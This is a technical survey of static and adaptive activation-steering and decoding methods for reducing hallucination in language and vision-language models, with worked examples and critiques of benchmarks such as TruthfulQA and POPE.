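# Activation steering and decoding interventions against hallucination in language and vision-language models: static and adaptive methods

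## Hallucination, hidden activations and next-token scores

Activation steering and decoding interventions change what a trained language model writes without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Steering changes the numbers the network computes on the way to each token, while a decoding intervention changes how the network's final scores are used to choose the token. Researchers have tried to use both to reduce hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that the supplied image or text does not support. Static methods apply the same correction to every input, while adaptive methods adjust the correction to the input.

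### Factual errors and unsupported descriptions

The definition covers two different failures. One is factual error, and one has to compare the output with the world to catch it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) traces such errors to two causes. In some cases, the model has not learned a skill well enough from its training data. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had not learned multiplication well enough and gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. In other cases, the model has learned a false claim from its training data. GPT-3 also wrote that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, probably because many people have written the same thing. Lin and colleagues call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood.

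One can catch an unsupported description by comparing the output with the input. A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image, and *Mixture of Decoding* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in such models as coherent text that contradicts the visual information or has no grounding in it. For example, "There is a fork beside the plate" is a plausible description of a dining table but may be wrong for a particular photograph. Naming or affirming an object that is not in the image is called object hallucination, and models often invent objects that are common in their training data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) checked the captions of four models and found that roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO, the photo collection behind much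 of the models' training data.

This difference affects what a correction can do. If the model describes a fork that isn't in the image, the input already contains the evidence against it, and a correction can try to make the model use that evidence. A correction may have nothing to bring out when the model never learned the fact in question.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess at facts they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals. The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

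### One token through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each one. For an image, a vision encoder produces vectors for patches of the picture, and a small connecting network maps them into the same space as the text vectors. The language model then processes these image tokens much as it processes text.

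The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Write $h_{l,t}$ for the vector at layer $l$ and token position $t$. Each layer computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{l+1,t} = h_{l,t} + a_{l,t} + m_{l,t}$$

Here $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from a small feed-forward network. The running sum is the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than overwrite it, a vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer stays in the sum and is part of every later layer's input.

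Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head turns the vectors into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. The weights in each row of $A$ are positive and add up to one, so a head's output at a position is a weighted average of the values at that position and the ones before it. A layer runs many heads side by side, and some steering methods act on single heads and leave the rest of the layer alone.

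The evidence that hallucinations are caused by low total attention weight on image tokens is poor in at least one vision-language model. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, 3,000 yes/no questions about objects. The model gave more attention to the image when its answers were wrong than when they were right.

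After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix and gets one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how sharp the distribution is. Suppose a model must complete "The capital of Australia is", and only three candidates matter: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. Canberra's probability is 67% at $T=1$, 87% at $T=0.5$ and 51% at $T=2$.

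The decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here Canberra. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so at $T=1$ the same model with the same knowledge names a wrong city in one answer out of three. Part of a measured hallucination rate can therefore come from random sampling. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, point out that greedy decoding can miss a very probable sentence that begins with a less probable word. Greedy decoding would also give the wrong answer every time if Sydney had the top logit.

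The model adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the process. If the first sentence of a caption mentions an invented object, the model therefore conditions on that mention when it writes the second.

### Where one can intervene

There are two places along this path to step in: the activations and the logits. (An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and position, or inside one head.) Steering replaces an activation $h$ with

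$$h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, a direction that researchers hope corresponds to something like truthfulness, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A decoding intervention waits until the logits exist and changes those, or changes the rule that picks from them. Contrastive decoding, for instance, subtracts the logits of a deliberately weakened run from those of the normal run. Wang and colleagues draw the same line between "latent space manipulation" and "decoding algorithms", and list prompting as a third way to influence a model after training.

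A change to the activations passes through all the remaining layers, which may amplify, alter or cancel it, so its effect on any particular word is hard to predict. A change to the logits has a more predictable effect on the next token, but it works only with scores the model has already produced. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means having the weights or the cooperation of the company that runs the model. Decoding methods often need only the full list of logits, though some need the internals as well.

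### Static and adaptive interventions

Anyone who builds such a correction has to settle four questions:

- whether to intervene at all on this input or token
- how strongly, which for steering means the size of $\alpha$
- in which direction, meaning which $v$, or whether to add or subtract a second set of logits
- at which layers, heads or tokens.

In a static intervention, the researcher fixes all four in advance, usually by testing settings on held-out examples, and applies them to every later input. An adaptive intervention computes at least one of the four during inference. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect a property such as truthfulness from activations, might switch the steering on only when it predicts a false answer, or scale $\alpha$ with its confidence. A router might choose among several vectors. A method might also act only on the tokens that name objects.

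Top-k and top-p sampling are a simple example of the difference between static and adaptive methods. Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most probable tokens, with the same $k$ at every step. Wang and colleagues explain that no single $k$ works well, because it excludes reasonable words when the probabilities are spread out and includes poor ones when they are concentrated. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$, so the number of tokens changes with the distribution. But $p$ itself stays fixed, and adaptive methods generally have a fixed setting like this, which can be badly chosen.

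Contrastive decoding counts as static when it always subtracts logits with the same weight, even though the logits it subtracts differ between inputs. Adaptive methods are not always better than static ones, because a probe or router can misclassify an input and trigger an unnecessary or wrong correction.

### What the benchmarks count

**TruthfulQA** has 817 questions in 38 categories, which Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out common misconceptions. "No comment" counts as a true answer, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. Researchers therefore often report True\*Info, the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. In the original tests, the best GPT-3 set-up gave true answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. MC1 is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model gives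 the one designated correct answer a higher likelihood than every false alternative. It measures how a model ranks ready-made answers, which may differ from what it would write. Neither score covers much beyond popular misconceptions, so a model could do well on both and still invent dates and citations.

**POPE** asks questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Li and colleagues built the original set from 500 photographs with six questions each, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from random, popular (common across the dataset) and adversarial (often found alongside objects in the picture) splits. Besides accuracy, papers report precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of present objects that get a "yes". They also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which favors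 "yes" answers. A model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7, as MultiModal-GPT did in the original tests with an accuracy of exactly 50%, while a model that always answers "no" gets zero.

POPE does not test colours, counts or positions, and its scores depend on how the evaluator reads the model's answers. Jayakumar and Thilak found that one plausible-looking piece of code compared the scores of "yes" and "no" without a leading space, two vocabulary entries that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produces at that point. With the correct entries, F1 on the adversarial split rose from 76.1 to 82.2, although the model's answers were the same. Five of the six papers they surveyed report gains for their methods on this split that are smaller than this 6.1-point difference, and none of the six states how it read the answers. The gains may well be real, but readers cannot confirm this from the published numbers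 alone.

**CHAIR**, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks free captions against a list of the objects in the image:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Neither formula penalises omissions, so short captions score well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-VL had a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 2.8% with an average caption length of 5.3, while LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 52.8% with an average length of 93.4. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. When Li and colleagues changed their request from "a short caption" to "a brief description", LLaVA's CHAIR<sub>I</sub> rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

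**MME** asks two similar questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Its score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly (Acc) to the percentage of images with both answers correct (Acc+), for a maximum of 200 per category. A model that always says "yes" gets 50. Hallucination papers mostly use the existence, count, position and colour categories. Each has only 30 images, so one wrong answer in an otherwise perfect category lowers the score by five points, and a lead of ten or fifteen points can come from just a few questions.

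**AMBER** combines captions with yes/no questions and extends the questions to attributes and relations. Its overall score is the average of F1 on the questions and $1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ on the captions, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. For example, when Chen and colleagues applied the contrastive method AvisC to LLaVA-NEXT, the AMBER score rose from 83.3 to 84.0 even though CHAIR<sub>I</sub> worsened from 12.0% to 14.2%.

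### Gaining accuracy by saying "yes"

POPE has a further weakness, which shows in the answer counts. Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B in a compressed 4-bit form on the random split. The model answered "yes" to 1,234 of 3,000 questions, although "yes" was correct for 1,500. It missed 309 objects that were present and affirmed only 43 that were absent.

Suppose a correction ignores the image and adds the same small bonus to the "yes" logit on every question. It flips only the answers where "no" had barely won. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical case in which it flips 200 answers, 140 about objects that are present and 60 about objects that are absent.

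| | Measured | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, answer "yes" | 1,191 | 1,331 |
| Object present, answer "no" | 309 | 169 |
| Object absent, answer "no" | 1,457 | 1,397 |
| Object absent, answer "yes" | 43 | 103 |
| Share of "yes" answers | 41.1% | 47.8% |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 90.9% |

Accuracy rises by 2.6 points, although the model's recognition of what is in the image has not improved. Wrong "yes" answers about absent objects, the error POPE is meant to catch, more than double. Changing answers from "no" to "yes" raises accuracy only if more than half of the changed answers were missed objects. Changing "no" answers at random would lower accuracy, since only about one in six is wrong, but that share can be much higher among an overcautious model's close calls.

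*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern. On the random split of MSCOCO, greedy decoding reaches 87.1% accuracy with 39.2% "yes" answers, and VCD, a contrastive method, reaches 88.6% with 46.4%. On the adversarial split of GQA, another image dataset, "yes" already makes up 54.0% of answers under greedy decoding. VCD raises that share to 63.3%, and accuracy drops from 80.9% to 78.0%.

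## How a static steering vector is built and applied

To build a static steering vector, researchers run examples of the behaviour they want and of its opposite through the model and record the activations. They then compute a direction from one group of activations to the other, and add a fixed multiple of it to the model's activations as it generates text. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed each vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

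### From paired answers to a vector

For truthfulness, the examples are usually questions followed by a true or a false answer. One text might ask what happens to people who crack their knuckles and answer "nothing in particular", while its partner answers "they get arthritis". Because both texts ask the same question, the difference between their activations should mostly reflect the answer. Researchers often record the activation at the last token, since attention allows it to include information from the whole text.

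The most common direction is the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(q_i, a_i^{\text{true}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(q_i, a_i^{\text{false}})$$

The steering vector can also be the weight vector of a linear probe trained to tell true answers from false ones, which is perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary. Another option is to subtract the activations within each pair and take the first principal component of the differences, the line along which they vary most. These methods usually give different directions. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, note that the difference of means is the best separating direction when the activations in each group spread equally in all directions. When the spread is uneven, the difference of means is a worse separator because it doesn't give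 less weight to the noisy dimensions.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that three questions gave these pairs:

| | True answer | False answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Question 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Question 3 | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Mean | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is $v = (2, 1)$. A new question produces the activation $h = (1, 3)$, and steering turns it into $h' = h + \alpha v$.

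Let the first number be the logit of a true next token and the second the logit of a false one. Without steering, the false token has 88% probability. At $\alpha = 1$ the activation is (3, 4) and the false token still leads with 73%. At $\alpha = 2$ the two tie at (5, 5), and at $\alpha = 3$ the activation is (7, 6) and the true token leads with 73%. Under greedy decoding the answer doesn't change until $\alpha$ passes 2, which is one reason weak steering can seem to have no effect.

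Researchers must also choose where to add the vector. Most try each layer on held-out questions and keep the one with the largest effect. Some steer only the tokens the model generates, and others also steer the prompt. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) count 14 such settings in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, from how the pairs are constructed to the scale of the vector.

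### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) first used this procedure to improve truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They suspected that models often represent the right answer internally but still write a wrong one. On LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, probes judged answers with accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy in answering questions. This comparison favors the probes because they only have to judge a given answer, and guessing would be right about half the time.

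Li and colleagues combined TruthfulQA's questions with true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 labelled texts. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of each text, trained one probe per head on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. They then ranked the heads by accuracy and steered only the top $K$:

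$$z_j' = z_j + \alpha\,\sigma_j\,\theta_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the output of head $j$ before the layer maps it back into the residual stream, $\theta_j$ is the difference of means for that head, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its activations along $\theta_j$. A sweep on a tenth of the questions led to $K = 48$, out of 1,024 heads, and $\alpha = 15$. The intervention therefore shifts each chosen head's output by fifteen standard deviations, far beyond its usual range.

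Because the added term is the same for every input, one can also add it to the model's biases once and save the result as an ordinary model that runs at the same speed.

Li and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took the directions from half of the questions and tested on the other half. The last column below, True\*Info divided by True, is the approximate share of informative answers.

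| | True (%) | True\*Info (%) | Informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 97 → 94 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99 → 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 93 → 84 |

Steering LLaMA-7B along the difference of means raised its True\*Info from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's weight vector and 31.2% for a random direction, so the gain depends on the direction chosen. Steering every attention head instead of a selection reached 35.4%. When both methods could use only 5% of the questions, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5% and steering scored 43.5%. Combining them scored 51.4%.

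In Vicuna's row, steering raised the share of true answers by 33 points, but the share of answers that gave no useful information also rose, from one in fourteen to about one in six. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength $\alpha$ on LLaMA-7B, the model gave more true answers but also answered "I have no comment" more often, and True\*Info rose and then fell. They recommend a higher $\alpha$ for users who mainly want to avoid false answers and a lower one for users who also want helpful answers.

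The same vectors also helped a little on other question sets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. But both tests only required the model to choose the correct answer over a false one that GPT-4 had written.

Later tests on newer models have been less favourable. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reimplements the method for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applies it to 100 questions. At the best strength, true answers rose from 66% to 68%, but informative answers fell from 69% to 65%, and answers that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 56% (the paper lists this last change as −2.0). These drops amount to only a few questions, too few to show harm, but a gain as large as Alpaca's would have been obvious. *The Truth Stays in the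 Family* (2026) reports modest gains in truthfulness and informativeness for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The vector may have less to correct in a model with more training in how to answer questions.

### Contrastive Activation Addition and representation engineering

Contrastive Activation Addition (Panickssery et al.) steers the whole residual stream at one layer instead of searching for heads to steer. The two texts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question, one followed by "A" and the other by "B", so they differ by a single token. The vector is the mean difference between the activations at that letter, and the method adds it at every position after the user's prompt. In a sweep over the layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, the effects were largest around layer 13.

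One of their seven vectors points towards hallucination, so subtracting it should reduce hallucination. They measured the average probability the model assigned to the hallucinating answer on 50 held-out questions. For Llama 2 13B Chat, it was 0.54 without steering, 0.42 after subtracting the vector and 0.78 after adding it. Adding the vector therefore changed the probability twice as much as subtracting it. In free text from the 7B model, GPT-4's rating of hallucination on a ten-point scale fell from 3.28 to 2.60.

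Subtracting the hallucination vector to reduce hallucination may also weaken a model's general knowledge, although Panickssery and colleagues consider the effect of steering on general knowledge insignificant. They rewrote questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with two options each, so that guessing gives 0.5. The 13B model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.64 with the vector added. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability to 0.57, which removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

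Researchers have since found several limits to this method. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that it adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moves about a third of inputs in the wrong direction. Vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely with the choice of examples, but those built from 200 to 500 are nearly identical, so too little data is not the main problem. Pham and colleagues report that on the newer Gemma-2-9B-IT, the method lowered the probability of the hallucinating answer only from 0.29 to 0.24, at the better of two steering strengths.

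Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used principal components instead of means. They gave the model the same text under an instruction to be truthful and under an instruction to be untruthful, and used the first principal component of the differences between the activations as a "reading vector". They first flipped the sign of every other difference, because principal component analysis subtracts the average of its inputs and would otherwise have removed the shift they were looking for.

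Reading vectors improved accuracy much more when used as classifiers than when used for steering. On TruthfulQA's MC1, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 31.0% when it ranked the answers by likelihood. When Zou and colleagues used reading vectors as classifiers to pick the answer, the score was between 55.0% and 58.9%, depending on the examples used to build the vector. When they added a reading vector to the activations and ranked by likelihood again, the score was only 34.1%. They infer from the gap between likelihood ranking and classification that the model knows the truth and is dishonest. A simpler explanation is that a common misconception can be more likely as text than its correction, whatever the activations encode.

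They also tried a "contrast vector", computed separately for each input. They ran the input with the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", then subtracted the activations. This raised MC1 to 47.9%, a gain more than five times that of the fixed vector on the same model, but it took more than three times as much compute. The contrast vector is an early adaptive method because its direction depends on the input.

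### Static directions compared on the same model

The original experiments used different models and scores, so their results don't show which direction is best. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared their method, which adjusts its strength to the input, with a range of static ones on LLaMA-7B. They tuned each method separately and used half of the TruthfulQA questions to find the vectors. The results for the static methods are below. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

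| | True (%) | True\*Info (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.0 | 23.1 | 2.16 |
| Random direction | 25.2 | 23.7 | 2.13 |
| Representation engineering | 32.2 | 25.4 | 3.35 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 27.0 | 25.7 | 2.21 |
| Inference-Time Intervention, probe weights | 29.3 | 27.6 | 2.36 |
| Inference-Time Intervention, difference of means | 38.1 | 29.9 | 2.88 |
| Mean-centring | 29.0 | 31.6 | 2.84 |

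Contrast-consistent search finds a direction without truth labels by requiring that the truth values it derives from the model's activations on paired statements be logically consistent. Mean-centring takes the average activation on a target dataset and subtracts the average over all training data.

Every static method beats the random direction, but the gains over no steering are only 2.3 to 8.5 points. The highest score, for mean-centring, can't be right as printed. Its True\*Info is 31.6% and its True is 29.0%, but True\*Info cannot exceed True because it counts only some of the true answers. If the two numbers were swapped by mistake, mean-centring would fall slightly behind the difference of means.

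The table also shows a tradeoff between truthfulness and informativeness. Steering with the difference of means produced the most true answers, but only about 78% of its answers were informative, compared with 96% for the unsteered model. Steering with the probe's weights improved truthfulness less but kept 94% of answers informative. Representation engineering changed the model's predictions most and barely improved True\*Info.

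Li and colleagues measured a gain of 11.8 points for the difference of means on this model, while Wang and colleagues found 6.8. Wang and colleagues had to use a different judge model because OpenAI had retired the one that scored the original answers. Their tuned setting also changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the original did. Differences in True\*Info between papers can therefore reflect the judge and the tuning as well as the method. Wang and colleagues add that, without examples in the prompt, both static and adaptive steering work poorly on LLaMA models larger than 7B, which answer "I have no comment" more often.

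Pham and colleagues tried to improve the difference of means itself. Their method, HiDRA, addresses a case that the mean misses. Suppose true answers have the values −2 and 2 along some dimension, and false answers are all at 0. Both means are zero, so the difference vanishes, although the groups are easy to tell apart by absolute value. HiDRA multiplies the activation by a random matrix $A$ with thousands of rows and applies a bent function $\sigma$ (LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers), so that some of this information shows up in the means. It computes the difference of means $d$ there, adds it and maps the result back:

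$$x \leftarrow A^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(Ax) + \alpha d\big)$$

The pseudo-inverse $A^{\dagger}$ undoes the multiplication by $A$. The settings $\alpha$ and $d$ are the same for every input, but the bend makes the final shift vary somewhat with $x$.

On Llama-3-8B, True\*Info rose from 34.9% without steering to 37.1% with Mean-AcT, a difference-of-means method, and to 39.1% with HiDRA. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 38.5%, 40.6% and 42.7%. But Gemma's share of true answers fell from 70.0% to 67.5% with HiDRA, so the whole gain came from more informative answers. Pham and colleagues used only 81 questions, split between finding the vectors and testing them, and reported the best result from eleven steering strengths. Each test question changes the truthfulness score by about 2.5 points, so gains of four points are weak evidence that static steering works better on these models than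 it did on LLaMA-7B.

### What happens as the strength rises

The strength $\alpha$ determines whether any of these vectors helps, and its scale differs between methods. In Inference-Time Intervention, $\alpha = 15$ means a shift of 15 standard deviations, while Contrastive Activation Addition multiplies a normalised vector by $\alpha$, usually between −2 and 2. Across methods, a weak vector changes little, a moderate one brings out the intended behaviour, and a strong one ruins the text.

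*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which the logits depend linearly on the activation. As steering strength increases, each token's logit rises at its own constant rate. Several tokens related to the target gain probability at first, but the token with the highest rate eventually takes nearly all of it. The probability of most tokens therefore rises, peaks and declines, and unrelated tokens peak earlier than related ones. At intermediate strengths, the model favours tokens related to the target but still spreads probability across several of them.

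They also derive the cost. For small $\alpha$, the cross-entropy rises by

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}}\;\alpha^2$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the average variance of those rates across tokens. Doubling a small strength quadruples the damage, while a very small one costs almost nothing. The derivation assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, but the real language models they tested, eleven in all, showed the same U-shape around zero.

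At very high strength, the output stops depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing logits, so only its direction matters, and a large $\alpha v$ determines that direction. In the two-number example, the activations (1, 3) and (3, −1) are at right angles. After adding $20v$, they are (41, 23) and (43, 19), about five degrees apart, leaving little to distinguish the two questions. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues applied a "joy" vector at $\alpha = 200$, the ten most probable next tokens included words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

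*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how text can break down under steering with emotion vectors. Some models repeat themselves, and others write incoherently, with Chinese tokens appearing in the output of Qwen2.5. Automatic checks that use another language model to score fluency can easily miss repetition, because repeated words are very predictable and therefore score well. Answers can also become less varied before the text breaks down. When Deshpande and colleagues steered two OLMo-2 models towards four unwanted behaviours, including hallucination, the answers became more alike as the steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour.

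Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which the output degenerates, then choosing the lower strength that produces the most target behaviour while keeping the rise in cross-entropy acceptable. This narrows the search but still gives one strength for all inputs. In their simplified model, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another.

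## Why one vector helps on some inputs and harms on others

A static vector can raise the average score on a benchmark while making many answers worse. Researchers who use such a vector make three assumptions, each of which can fail on its own: that a single direction corrects every error, that a single strength suits every activation, and that every token needs the correction.

### What would make each assumption fail

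Let $m$ be the logit of a true answer minus the logit of a false one. A small steering step changes it by about

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\, v \cdot g(h)$$

where $g(h)$ is the gradient, the direction in which $m$ rises fastest from the activation $h$. Steering helps if $v$ and $g(h)$ are less than 90 degrees apart and hurts if they are further apart.

A single direction can help on many inputs even when their gradients differ. If two gradients are 60 degrees apart, the direction halfway between them is 30 degrees from each and helps both inputs. One direction can help every input unless the gradients cancel, meaning that some weighted average of them, with no negative weights, is zero.

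A single strength fails when inputs need shifts of very different sizes, because a strength large enough for the hardest inputs damages the easiest. But adjusting a positive $\alpha$ cannot change the sign of $v \cdot g(h)$. If a small step moves an input the wrong way, a method that adjusts only the strength can at best turn the correction off or reverse it.

Steering every token is a mistake if errors depend on a few tokens and steering the others does harm. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong. But the model may select a city before it writes the name, and attention passes the effects of steering earlier tokens on to later ones, so steering only the last word could lose some of the benefit.

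### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. It applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA and a set on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each question, Tan, Chanin and colleagues recorded the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. The slope of a line fitted to these points is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

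Every dataset contained questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets these were almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets and found nearly the same best layers, so steering at the wrong layer does not explain the negative slopes. Datasets that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

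Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, the vector worked better when the desired answer was option A, and in others when it was option B. Many datasets also showed a difference between "Yes" and "No". These differences appeared even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the position of the desired answer before computing the vectors. The format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

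Braun and colleagues examined the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to find out why steering helps on some inputs and harms on others. They used 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, computing each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of inputs overall, and on 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

These percentages count every input whose logit difference fell, even if the fall was too small to change the answer. A direction unrelated to the behaviour would move about half of the inputs each way, so a dataset near 50% may have a useless vector rather than a harmful one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), the longer account of this work, reports that about half of the inputs moved the wrong way in the six least steerable datasets, where the average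 effect was negative for some prompt formats. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% moved the wrong way, depending on the format. These vectors clearly work on average, so the reversals there are better evidence that one vector can help some inputs and harm others.

### Using the vector under another prompt

A vector also has to work under prompts other than those used to compute it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour, which for TruthfulQA was "You always respond truthfully" or "You always respond untruthfully". They computed vectors under one prompt and applied them under another, including cases where the two prompts gave opposite instructions.

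Datasets that were easier to steer than others under the original prompt usually remained so under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, the vectors had less effect on average under the new prompt, especially in Qwen.

The loss tended to be greater when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. The correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but the pattern is a drawback when correcting a model, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it does not normally do.

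### When the difference vectors disagree

Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences between paired activations, so it matters whether those differences point the same way. Suppose that four questions give these difference vectors:

| | True minus false | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (5, 1) | 5.1 |
| Question 2 | (3, 1) | 3.2 |
| Question 3 | (−4, 1) | 4.1 |
| Question 4 | (−4, 1) | 4.1 |
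| Mean | (0, 1) | 1.0 |

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the steering vector is the mean difference between true and false answers over four questions. The first number is much higher for the true answer on questions 1 and 2, and much lower on questions 3 and 4. The second number reflects an incidental difference, such as the slightly more cautious wording of true answers. The large differences in the first number cancel in the mean, leaving only the difference in the second, so steering with this vector makes every answer more cautious without improving accuracy.

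If question 3 had given (4, 1) instead, the mean would be (2, 1). Steering with this mean would move questions 1 to 3 the right way and question 4 the wrong way, and a researcher who looked only at the average effect would see a success.

Braun and colleagues measured this disagreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Datasets with more agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

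Cancellation also makes the steering vector shorter than the difference vectors it averages. Braun found that a typical difference vector was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. For the four questions in the table, the ratio is 4.1. If the difference vectors have equal length, a ratio of two means that their average cosine with the steering vector is 0.5, so even in the most steerable datasets the steering vector was roughly 60 degrees from a typical difference vector.

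The other predictor was how well the steering direction separates the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues projected all activations onto the line through the two group means and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along the line. A high $d'$ means that the groups barely overlap, and it also went with larger and more reliable effects. Both measures can warn researchers about a bad vector before they use it, but they describe whole datasets and cannot identify which inputs will move the wrong way.

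Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations and found directions that separated the groups almost completely, even in less steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the classifiers had 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and a linear classifier can separate that many points in 4,096 dimensions under almost any labelling.

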